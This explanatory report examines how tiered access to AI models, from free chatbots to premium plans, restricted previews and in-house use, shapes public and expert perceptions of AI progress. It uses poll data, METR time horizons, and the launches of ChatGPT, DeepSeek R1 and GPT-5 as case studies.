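# How tiered access to frontier AI models shapes perceptions of AI progress

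## Who can use which AI models, and how people judge AI from what they see

AI companies offer several models at the same time, and these differ greatly in capability. A model is the trained program that produces the answers in a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. Most people who use AI never use a frontier model, but use free chatbots that run on smaller, cheaper models. A minority pay for stronger models, a few selected organisations get new models early, and staff at AI companies work with models that nobody outside can use.

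An access tier is a group whose members may use the same models to the same extent. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) that the first subscriptions were meant to keep the site usable when demand exceeded computing power, and that the revenue was "a really nice side effect". Tiers may also have affected opinions of AI, because people judge it partly by what it does for them. A legislator with a free account and a programmer with an expensive one could read the same story about AI progress and disagree about whether to believe it. According to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, AI feels like a revolution to heavy users of frontier models and like a smarter search bar to the average person. In early 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that people who know only the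 free chatbots underrate AI.

Something other than access may explain why people judge AI differently, though. Programmers give AI long tasks with checkable answers, which frontier models do especially well, and most other people have no such tasks. Heavy users also learn by practice what to ask for. AI companies advertise their strongest models, and their employees' money and reputations depend on those models, so it is quite possible that people in the top tier overrate AI while people in the bottom tier underrate it. Showing that tiers distort judgement would require ruling out these explanations first.

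### The tiers in late 2026

ChatGPT is a convenient example because OpenAI publishes what each plan includes. Of the company's model sizes, Astra is the most capable, Sol is for everyday professional work, and Luna is fast and cheap. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), subscribers to the Plus plan and above began to get GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026, and free accounts began to get the weaker GPT-6 Luna in ordinary chat the next day.

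Free users can send unlimited everyday text messages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists separate limits for file uploads, image generation, voice and data analysis. A Think button gives Luna longer to work on a hard question, so free users now have something close to a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's low-cost Go plan offers the same Luna and the same unlimited text chats, with higher limits on some features. Counts of paying subscribers therefore include people whose model is no stronger than the free one.

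The Plus plan costs $20 a month. Besides Sol in chat, it includes ChatGPT Work and Codex, where models act as agents, using tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal to carry out tasks of many steps on their own. Work produces things like documents and spreadsheets, and Codex writes software. Plus subscribers can use Astra in both, but OpenAI estimates that the plan covers only 5 to 45 Astra messages in a five-hour window, compared with 350 to 3,000 with GPT-6 Luna. A weekly limit may also apply. The ranges are wide because a single message can start a small job or a very large one. Since the plan covers roughly 70 times as many messages with Luna as with Astra, a subscriber who works all day has a strong reason to avoid Astra, the best model, most of the time.

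The newest models went to these agent products first. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) announces both models for Work, Codex and the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

The premium plans above Plus cost $100, $200 and $500 a month, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. None of the three currently has a five-hour limit in Work and Codex. Subscribers can also use GPT-6 Pro in ordinary chat, which runs on Astra and is not included in Plus. Since 16 October, GPT-6 Pro has been able to run several agents in parallel on different parts of a task. The $500 plan adds faster service for the same models, so beyond Plus, paying more mostly buys more usage and speed.

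More expensive subscriptions also give earlier access. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. At first they went to Pro and Business Premium users, though Pro subscribers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area had to wait. Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide in the first days of December, about nine weeks after the premium launch. The full access lag, the time between a capability first existing and a given group being able to use it, also includes the weeks or months OpenAI had dots running in-house. For free users the wait may be indefinite. Before OpenAI launched dots, Turley said that an assistant of this kind might have to stay behind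 the paywall because it could cost so much to run.

The next tier is the restricted preview, which has no price and is open only to chosen organisations or testers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began that way, and Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small number of trusted organisations while it sold a weaker related model, Fable, to the public. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI invited life-science labs at US universities to apply for up to 30 free business accounts each, but labs that get the accounts still need separate "trusted-access" approval before they can use GPT-Rosalind.

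Staff at the AI companies have the widest access, and some use models that have not been released to customers. OpenAI doesn't publish its own researchers' allowances, so outsiders have to infer them from partial evidence. In *AI adoption and use*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Yafah Edelman and Luke Emberson estimated on 5 October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had lately been doubling about every month, valued at the prices outside developers pay. Someone on a $20 plan with a weekly cap could not increase their use at that rate for long.

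### How many people each tier holds

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and in early December 2026 OpenAI counted more than 100 million paying subscribers, or roughly one weekly user in twelve. The company reported 50 million in February, but Faisal points out that the earlier figure covered only consumer plans, while the new one also includes business subscriptions, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast the paid tier has grown. The share of users with a model better than Luna is probably smaller than one in twelve, since Go is a paid plan.

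For the United States, a survey provides better data than company announcements. In early March 2026, the polling firm Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 adults for Epoch AI, using a panel it recruits by randomly sampling postal addresses. Only 4% of adults paid for ChatGPT themselves, and another 3% had a subscription through an employer or school. The figures were 3% and 3% for Google's Gemini, and 1% and 1% for Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft Copilot's were much higher overall, at 5% and 10%.

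Copilot's lead is weak evidence of enthusiasm for it. Microsoft bundles Copilot with office software that companies buy for whole workforces, and Epoch AI's analysts think this likely explains the number. Of the 2,021 respondents, 490 (about a quarter before weighting) reported having a subscription to at least one of six leading services, and 314 of those had Copilot. Bank records suggest that far fewer people deliberately pay for AI. The Bank of America Institute, which studies the bank's customer transactions, found that about 3% of US households were paying for AI in February 2026.

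The number of people on the premium tier is harder to estimate. In an Ipsos survey, a quarter of the 165 ChatGPT subscribers said they had Pro, and another 30% did not know which version they had. A quarter seems too high for a plan that now starts at $100 a month, so some respondents had probably mixed up the names. Among 122 Gemini subscribers, 2% reported having Google's top plan and 43% were unsure which plan they had. This confusion also matters for how people judge AI, because they can discount a disappointing answer from a weaker model only if they know the model is weaker.

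### What most people do with AI

About half of American adults (49%) had used no AI service in the week before the March poll. Use among the rest was mostly light. A third of them used AI on only one day, and 16% used it nearly every day. On their heaviest day, 62% did one or two quick tasks, and 6% relied on AI throughout the day. When asked what they had ever used AI for, 80% of users said they had looked up information or sought a recommendation, 59% had written or edited text, and 37% had done technical work such as mathematics, data analysis or programming.

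Only 9% of AI users had ever used an agent, a system that completes tasks autonomously. That is about one adult in twenty, assuming that people who had not used AI that week had never used an agent. The share has surely risen in the nine months since, given how many agents companies have launched. Epoch AI has begun a monthly tracker, which surveyed 2,015 adults in its first wave in October 2026, but Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that several questions have changed since March and that the new wording may affect the answers.

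Ipsos also asked how often a service had moved people to a less capable or slower version. In the spring, OpenAI gave free users 10 messages every five hours on its default model before switching them to a weaker one, while Plus subscribers got up to 1,280 messages a day. Only 18% of AI users had noticed a switch at least once or twice a month, 57% answered "never", and 25% were not sure. Many of the 57% were probably right, because people who use AI for a quick task or two seldom send 10 messages in an afternoon. The 25% who were unsure did not know whether their answers came from the better model or the weaker one.

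Free users of ChatGPT no longer encounter that switch, because in August 2026 OpenAI made Luna their default model and lifted the cap on text chats (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). The change removed an annoyance, but also one of the few moments when free users learned that a stronger model existed. ChatGPT does still show them an offer to upgrade next to the Think button.

In the March poll, employed AI users with paid subscriptions were more likely than those on free plans to use AI at least as much for work as for personal matters. The share was 38% for people on free plans, 58% for those who paid for their own subscription, and 76% for those whose employer paid. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) offers two explanations and does not choose between them. Employers may create the habit by providing paid tools, or workers with demanding tasks may hit the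 limits of the free version and then get a subscription, sometimes by asking their employer for one.

Whether opinions about AI can be attributed to access depends on which of these explanations is right. If the people who subscribe are those with demanding jobs that suit AI, they would think more highly of it than free users even if everyone had the same model, because they would be giving it more rewarding work. A poll that interviews each person once cannot distinguish this from an effect of the better model. Researchers would have to give similar people different models, or follow the same people as they changed tier.

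### The ways people learn what AI can do

People get their ideas about AI partly from using it, and this is the only source that changing tiers directly affects. Someone who upgrades from Luna to Sol gets different answers the same day.

Many people encounter AI inside other products, often without looking for it. Of the respondents who said they had used Gemini in the past week, 47% had seen an AI summary at the top of ordinary Google search results, and 39% had opened Gemini itself and typed a question. (They could give more than one answer.) The gap was wider for Meta AI, which 55% had used inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger and 21% had used on its own site or app. In these products the provider picks the model, and a ChatGPT subscription doesn't change it. A company that produces summaries for an enormous number of searches has good reason to pick a cheap model. Someone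 who sincerely reports having "used Google's AI" may mean only that they once read a summary above their search results.

People also learn about AI from the news, which requires no account. Access still affects this coverage because it determines which models journalists can try themselves and when they must rely on other people's claims. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 13% of US adults get news from chatbots, so some people hear about the latest frontier model from whatever model their own account includes.

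Demonstrations are vivid, but someone has always chosen what to show. Companies show tasks that went well. Enthusiasts with premium accounts post their successes more readily than their failures, while sceptics do the reverse. Viewers without access cannot try their own questions to check how typical a demonstration was.

Test scores are harder to cherry-pick if outsiders can run the tests. Anyone who can pay for access to a public model can repeat them. For a model in restricted preview, readers depend on the chosen testers and the system card, the developer's published report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. Most people never see test scores anyway. Axios notes that only a tiny share of the country is fluent enough to compare two frontier models on a coding benchmark.

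The last channel is what insiders report about models only they have used. They have the most direct experience, but they also have a stake in the company and work with people who share their outlook. Outsiders can check very little of what they say until the model, or one like it, is released.

So in every channel except the first, access affects perceptions indirectly, by limiting who can speak from experience and who can check what they say. People's own use of AI may also affect how they interpret what they learn through the other channels. Someone whose free chatbot has just got a train timetable wrong may well dismiss a headline about AI proving theorems, even when the headline is true. Whether many people reason this way is an empirical question, and they might just as easily trust the news over their own experience.

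### Time horizons and the cost of an old model

The most convenient measure of how far behind an old model leaves its user is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time the tasks take people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This does not mean that the model runs for two hours, or that anyone could rely on it for a task of that length.

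In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Those two figures imply an average doubling time of a little over four months, somewhat slower than the current pace, but the comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

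If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model *m* months behind the frontier has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6). That factor is about 3 at six months and about 10 at twelve. If the frontier is at 27 hours, a model six months behind would manage tasks of about eight and a half hours, and a model a year behind would manage tasks of less than three hours.

The same calculation shows how access could make people's reactions come in bunches. The table below illustrates this with invented users and no real product. Everyone starts with a one-hour model. The subscriber moves to the latest frontier model every 3.6 months, and the free user once a year.

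| Months elapsed | Frontier | Subscriber's model | Free user's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 3.6 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 7.2 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| 10.8 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| 12 | 10 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours |

The subscriber sees three doublings during the year, each noticeable but not shocking. The free user sees no change for twelve months, then a tenfold jump in a day. If people judged AI only by the models available on their own accounts, the free user would spend most of the year thinking that progress had stalled, and would then be baffled by the jump. In the last row, the free user briefly overtakes the subscriber because of the assumption that a free upgrade goes all the way to the frontier, which is not how OpenAI currently does it.

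Unlike in the illustration, free users now get fairly recent models, but ones that were never the strongest available. OpenAI moved them to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026 and to GPT-6 Luna in October, so they waited about two months for an upgrade, much less than a year. Luna is the economy model of its generation, and a lag in months does not capture that kind of gap in capability very well.

METR's tasks also cover a narrow range of what people do. They are largely software work, and a tenfold difference there may shrink to almost nothing elsewhere. In August, OpenAI ran an internal test on financial, medical and legal prompts that called for factual detail. Compared with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common from GPT-5.6 Luna, the free model, and 68% less common from GPT-5.6 Sol, the paid one. On questions like these, free users got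 most of the improvement that subscribers got. The 62% of AI users who do one or two quick tasks on their busiest day would have trouble telling a model with a three-hour horizon from one with a 27-hour horizon, whatever plan they were on, because they never ask for anything that takes three hours.

Finally, people can read about a product before they can use it. Newspapers could write about dots from the end of September, nine weeks before Plus subscribers could create one, and a reader who believed the coverage could have revised their view of AI in the first week. The free user's column in the table is a poor guide to when such a reader would be surprised. It is a better guide for people who have heard many technology companies promise a revolution and prefer to try a product before judging it.

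## ChatGPT in 2022 and DeepSeek R1 in 2025: public reactions that followed free release

Two of the largest public reactions to AI followed free releases of models that were already behind the frontier. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about three months after it had finished training the stronger GPT-4. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a month after OpenAI had announced the stronger o3. People seem to have believed in a new capability only once they could try it. But each launch also changed other things, some of which may have mattered more than access.

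### What developers could do before ChatGPT

OpenAI began offering its language models to developers through its API in 2020. At first developers had to apply, and the waiting list for GPT-3 held tens of thousands of people, according to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*. OpenAI dropped the list on 18 November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). Developers in supported countries could then open an account and try the models by typing requests into a web page called the Playground. New accounts came with free credits, so people could experiment for a while without paying.

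The models improved over the following year. In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions, and early that year it finished training the GPT-3.5 series, from which ChatGPT descends. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT came out. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, said in the same interview that the models did not differ substantially in raw ability on standard benchmarks. Two days before the launch, developers also got a new GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, which VentureBeat (2022) described as reportedly better at complex instructions and longer writing.

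In the summer of 2022, a developer could already get a passable summary, translation or draft from a model much like the one behind ChatGPT, which amazed many people that December. But OpenAI's rules made it hard to offer the public an open-ended chatbot built on that model. Its guidelines restricted chatbots to a clear business or user-value purpose, according to *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a thread on its developer forum. One developer in the thread complained that a rule change had ended work on a half-built product. On the same forum, an undated answer to the question *Is it allowed if I use the API for an open-ended Conversational AI?* was no, because users might become attached to the bot or ask it for medical or legal advice.

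OpenAI enforced these rules. Around the start of September 2021, it moved to cut off Samantha, a customisable GPT-3 chatbot that the game developer Jason Rohrer had opened to the public. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that Rohrer had refused OpenAI's terms, which included an automated monitoring tool. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that developers needed approval for their apps until 25 October 2022 and had to register them until 9 November. OpenAI launched its own general chatbot, ChatGPT, three weeks later.

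### The launch of ChatGPT

ChatGPT was a free web page with a text box. The model behind it had extra training, which OpenAI (2022) described in its launch post. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI used the rankings to reward the model for the kind of reply people preferred. InstructGPT had been trained in almost the same way, so the conversations were the main addition.

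The difference between InstructGPT and ChatGPT was easy to see. When someone asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT answered as if the visit had happened and said he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. ChatGPT could also answer follow-up questions, so people who got a poor answer could say what was wrong with it and try again.

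Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT's launch. Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that early testers did not take to the chatbot because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. The company then tried building specialist chatbots for professionals, ran into trouble, and released ChatGPT almost as a last resort. According to an account that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) quoted, some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

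Companies and investors reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. By late January 2023, Google had reportedly declared an internal "code red", Microsoft had announced an investment of up to $10 billion in OpenAI, and venture capitalists were competing for the company's shares. Politicians took longer. A US Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about AI regulation on 16 May 2023, more than five months after the launch. By then OpenAI had also released GPT-4, so the senators were responding to two generations of model.

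### Whether free access or the chat format caused the reaction

Price explains little of the delay. For a year before the launch, people could sign up for the API and try the models on free credits, but the general public took almost no notice. OpenAI had aimed the API at programmers, and Heaven notes that the company had never pitched the earlier models to the public. OpenAI did not add ChatGPT's own model to the paid API until March 2023, so for three months after the launch the public had free use of a model that paying developers could not get through the API (Fortune, 2023).

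The chat format is a better explanation, and the one ChatGPT's makers tend to give. Schulman called ChatGPT more accessible and usable than its predecessors, and Leike stressed that it talked in dialogue and tried to be helpful. Altman later said, in remarks published by Fast Company Middle East, that OpenAI had noticed how much developers enjoyed talking to the model in the Playground. The Playground was a page built for testing, and most people would never have opened it.

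Still, the format cannot have been enough on its own. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that OpenAI had to pay about 200 testers to use ChatGPT before its release. They had the chat window and roughly the same model, but were not eager for more. Other accounts conflict with this. Schulman said in 2023 that testers had liked it, and his colleague Liam Fedus said that the private trial had given the team confidence. The testers also did not have a large public trying ChatGPT alongside them. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling with screenshots in the days after release, and anyone who saw one could put their own question to the same model a minute later. A subscription would have hindered that, though nobody can say by how much, because OpenAI did not try launching ChatGPT behind a paywall first.

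The chat format was also partly a matter of access, because several companies had it before November 2022 but the public could hardly use it anywhere. OpenAI's rules had discouraged outsiders from building an open-ended chatbot on its models. DeepMind kept its comparable chatbot, Sparrow, in-house for security reasons, and Google offered LaMDA only in a test environment, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Free accounts had existed for a year and changed little, but permission to talk to a capable chatbot about anything was new and probably explains a large part of the reaction.

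GPT-4 is a much clearer case of an access lag. By Brockman's account, it finished training in about August 2022, and OpenAI released it about seven months later, in March 2023. Rumours about it were circulating on the day ChatGPT launched, and Kahn mentioned in January that it was in beta testing, so attentive readers knew that a stronger model existed but not what it could do. Through that winter, ChatGPT amazed or worried the public, although its makers already found the model hard to take seriously.

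Access affected the insiders' judgement too. Brockman said that whenever OpenAI has a new model, "All we see is just flaws in the previous one." He had expected people to love GPT-4, but not GPT-3.5. He was speaking nearly four years later, as an executive with an interest in how the story sounds, but the betting pool suggests that his colleagues also underestimated GPT-3.5's appeal. Because they knew more than the public about what AI could do, they misjudged how an older model would look to someone who had never used one.

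From March 2023 price mattered more, because ChatGPT's free users stayed on the older model while subscribers could use GPT-4. In remarks that Willison (2023) quoted that December, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, said that when he asked audiences which version they had tried, almost every hand went up for free ChatGPT and almost none for GPT-4. Mollick increasingly thought that giving away the "bad" AI made people miss why a minority found the technology so important. A show of hands at a lecture is weak evidence, and it doesn't establish that people unimpressed by AI would have been impressed by GPT-4. The gap he described reopened with the next kind of model.

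### Reasoning models before DeepSeek

For their first four months, the public could use OpenAI's reasoning models only by paying. DeepSeek then gave a similar one away.

| Date | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | Paying users |
| Early December 2024 | OpenAI's full o1 | Paying users, with the most generous access on a new $200-a-month plan |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 (announcement only) | Safety and security testers |
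| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model | Anyone, free |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Anyone, free |
| 31 January 2025 | OpenAI's o3-mini | Anyone, with tighter limits on free accounts |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's full o3 | Paying users |

OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 72% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in open-source software. The best score a year earlier had been 4.4%. The model also beat OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on a competitive programming test. François Chollet, who co-created a benchmark meant to be hard for AI and whom some regard as a sceptic, called o3 a "genuine breakthrough".

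In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, an essay for TIME, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) complained that many mainstream news sites had not mentioned o3 in the weeks after its announcement, while headlines suggested that AI was slowing down. In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, he named the New York Times, WIRED, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg among the outlets with such headlines the day after the announcement.

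Lovely somewhat overstated the lack of coverage of o3. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*, covered o3 for Fortune the same afternoon and asked in her headline whether this was artificial general intelligence. The trade site SiliconANGLE also ran a story that day. The New York Times, which also published a slowdown story, reported the o3 results in an article that Human Progress excerpted. A Malaysian newspaper ran matching text on 26 December under the headline *OpenAI unveils artificial intelligence that can 'reason' through math and science problems* (2024). Lovely gave examples but did not count articles, so it remains unclear how lopsided the coverage was.

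Lack of access probably did make o3 harder to cover. Reporters could not try the model and had to attribute its scores to OpenAI. The company had not said when customers might get it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024), although the Times reported a plan to release it early in the new year. But the announcement also came on the last Friday before Christmas, at the end of twelve days of OpenAI product news, and either fact could have reduced coverage. The slowdown stories also had some basis. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI cofounder, had said in November that simply making models bigger was no longer producing the gains it once had. That could be true even while a newer method, training models to reason, was advancing quickly.

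Lovely feared that the public and policymakers would ignore progress they couldn't see first-hand. He gave two reasons, though he didn't clearly separate them. The first was that consumers were using chatbots that still made silly mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry". The second was that most people don't do graduate-level science, so they wouldn't notice a model getting better at it. Free access would help with the first problem but not the second. R1's release soon showed how people reacted when everyone could use a reasoning model.

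### DeepSeek's app and the fall in Nvidia's shares

Dario Amodei estimated in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from late January 2025, that R1 performed about as well as o1. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and DeepSeek, and he was defending American limits on chip sales to China, so he had reasons to play DeepSeek down. Still, he was well placed to judge the model. If he was right, the public was getting for free what paying users had had since autumn 2024.

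DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store, which "rocked the technology world" and shook US markets, according to a report carried by NBC DFW. On Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%, and President Donald Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Two days later, Amodei published his essay, and Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued the opposite, that the controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to do more with fewer chips.

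Three things besides free access could explain the reaction to R1. DeepSeek had reported a training cost of just $5.6 million, it was Chinese, and it had published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware could run a copy. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, offers a rough test of all four explanations. It came out in late December with open weights, people could use it free on DeepSeek's website, and the $5.6 million figure was actually for V3. Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation and "should have made people take notice a month ago". Most people did not, so the four factors were not enough, even together, to draw wide attention in the last week of December.

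R1 added reasoning and showed users its chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI had hidden o1's. Amodei suspected that showing it was one of the main reasons for the attention R1 received. His explanation is plausible but hard to check. The news about V3 may have needed a month and the end of the holidays to spread, or DeepSeek's cost figure may have meant more to people once the company had matched a model OpenAI was selling.

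#### What free access can explain

Of the public reactions to R1, the App Store ranking is the one that free access explains best. Millions of people who had never paid for a chatbot could now use a reasoning model, so they saw four months of progress at once. But news coverage also drove downloads, and the downloads drew more coverage. The ranking measures how many people are currently installing an app, not whether they found its answers any better.

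Free access explains the fall in Nvidia's shares much less well. Investors sell a chip maker's shares when they expect it to sell fewer chips, and a popular free app ought to increase demand for chips. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributes the fall in technology stocks to the apparent drop in training costs and to DeepSeek's low prices for R1. Those prices are a form of access, but investors cared about them as evidence of what AI costs to run. The app may have drawn attention to a cost figure that had been public for a month. If so, the shares fell because of beliefs about cost, and access affected the timing.

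Amodei argued that many of those beliefs were mistaken. DeepSeek's figure covered a single training run, but people compared it with the billions that American companies spent on their whole research effort. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comparable Anthropic model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was behind year-old American models by another factor of two. On those assumptions, it would have been normal for V3 to cost one-eighth as much to train as those models. He called the drop in Nvidia's share price baffling. Investors could have misjudged training costs on any access tier, since no subscription reveals what a model cost to train.

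The official reaction was mostly about China. Brookings, RAND and Amodei disagreed about export controls, but all three discussed R1 in terms of whether the United States could stay ahead. A free model from a French company probably would not have started the same argument in Washington. Still, free access gave politicians a concrete example, an app their constituents were installing, whereas they knew o3, the stronger model, only from its scores.

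R1's open weights mattered mainly to specialists, since few people who downloaded the app had any use for them. Outside engineers could run R1 themselves and verify its size, which let them check at least part of the story about its cost. With o3, they had to trust OpenAI's results. R1 caused an uproar, while o3 drew little attention despite being the stronger model. The comparison can't show how much of this difference was due to access, because o3 was also American, came with no surprising claim about cheap training, and appeared just before Christmas.

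OpenAI's next release is a slightly better comparison. Free users of ChatGPT got their first reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 and four days after the fall in Nvidia's shares. *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, notes how soon the release came after R1. OpenAI had announced the o3 family in December, so DeepSeek can't have prompted the model itself, but it may have influenced how much access free users got. This free reasoning model came from an American company, with closed weights and no unusually low training cost, and nothing like the panic of 27 January followed. That is surely in part because o3-mini came second, and perhaps also because of how OpenAI offered it. Free users had to select a "Reason" option before ChatGPT would use the new model, so anyone who never selected it would have noticed no change.

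## GPT-5 in August 2025: one launch seen from different tiers

With the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing between a fast model and a reasoning model for users, so they no longer had to find the reasoning models themselves. OpenAI began giving both models to free users and subscribers on the same day. Several leading publications were soon asking whether AI progress had stalled. If lack of access was the main reason people underrated AI, the launch should have raised their opinion of it.

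### What each group got

GPT-5 was several models under one name. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for hard ones, and "mini" versions that take over when a user reaches a usage limit. It presents the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o, the reasoning model (GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT) as the successor to o3, and GPT-5 Pro as the successor to o3 Pro. How much improvement people saw therefore depended on which model they had used before and which GPT-5 model answered them.

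The launch-day limits below come from BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025), and the earlier Plus limits from Android Authority.

| Plan | Before the launch | On launch day |
|---|---|---|
| Free | GPT-4o by default, reasoning only on request | 10 GPT-5 messages every five hours, then mini; one GPT-5 Thinking message a day |
| Plus ($20 a month) | GPT-4o, 100 o3 messages a week, and daily allowances for smaller reasoning models | 80 GPT-5 messages every three hours, then mini; 200 GPT-5 Thinking messages a week; no older models |
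| Pro ($200 a month) | GPT-4o, o3 and o3 Pro | Unlimited GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking; GPT-5 Pro; older models through a setting |

Free users had the most to gain from GPT-5. They could already ask for a reasoning model, but according to Engadget's *GPT-5 is here and it's free for everyone*, most didn't know that OpenAI had anything more capable than the default. Altman also wrote on launch day that most of the world had only used models like GPT-4o. He added that OpenAI could release "much, much smarter models" but had aimed GPT-5 at mass use and a low price.

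Plus subscribers had less to gain because they already had o3. Whether OpenAI cut their reasoning allowance depends on how one counts. They could now pick GPT-5 Thinking 200 times a week, twice their old allowance for o3. But the older models disappeared from their menu, including o4-mini-high, which they could use 100 times a day, and o4-mini, which they could use 300 times a day. With o3, these had given them 2,900 reasoning messages a week. The new limit didn't include messages that ChatGPT automatically sent to the reasoning model. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reports that three days after the launch, Altman promised Plus subscribers 3,000 reasoning messages a week, slightly more than the old total.

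Pro subscribers lost almost nothing. They kept the older models and could choose the strongest new one whenever they liked.

Some people who thought they were judging GPT-5 may not have had it yet. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI keeps GPT-4o active and doubles GPT-5 usage for some users* reports that, more than 24 hours after the launch, its writer had GPT-5 on his iPhone but still had GPT-4o on his Mac and on the web.

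#### Journalists and early testers

OpenAI briefed reporters before the launch. Casey Newton attended and wrote in Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive* that Altman called the model a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) but said it was not AGI itself. AGI roughly means AI that can do most valuable work better than people. When a reporter raised the idea that progress was slowing, Altman replied that he saw "orders of magnitude more gains in front of us". Newton predicted that the release would set off another round of talk about AI hitting a wall.

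A few reviewers had spent longer with the models. In *GPT-5*, Willison (2025) reported two weeks of daily use and called GPT-5 his new favourite, though "not a dramatic departure" from earlier models. He disclosed that OpenAI had also invited him and four other developers to its headquarters, where they were paid to try the models for a couple of hours in front of a film crew. He had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the other four may have too.

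Early testers used GPT-5 differently from how most people would. Shumer used Thinking mode almost exclusively. Theo Browne, another of the five developers, praised GPT-5 and then faced accusations of being a shill. He later said the released version differed from the one he had tested, according to Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, suspected that some people with early access would have praised any model. Even a scrupulous reviewer who stayed in Thinking mode was describing a mode that free users could select once a day.

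### The router and its failure

A router is software that decides which model answers a user's message. OpenAI's router chose a model based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the need for tools, and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI kept training it on signals such as when users switched models themselves. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman told journalists the old menu of models was a "very confusing mess", which the router would replace.

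In a post that Willison (2025) quoted, Altman wrote that the router had broken and been out of action for a chunk of launch day, and that as a result GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". He promised to adjust how the router chose between models, show users which model was answering, and make it easier to ask for reasoning.

Even when it worked, the router could choose a weaker model most of the time. Ethan Mollick tested GPT-5 before the launch and reported the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He asked it to write code that would draw an otter using a laptop on a plane, which is hard because the model has to build the picture from simple shapes without seeing it. About two-thirds of the time, the router treated the request as easy, and the picture was poor. The rest of the time it picked a reasoning model, which spent six or seven seconds and drew a much better otter. Adding "think hard"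 to the request made the router more likely to pick a reasoning model, and premium subscribers could select the stronger model themselves.

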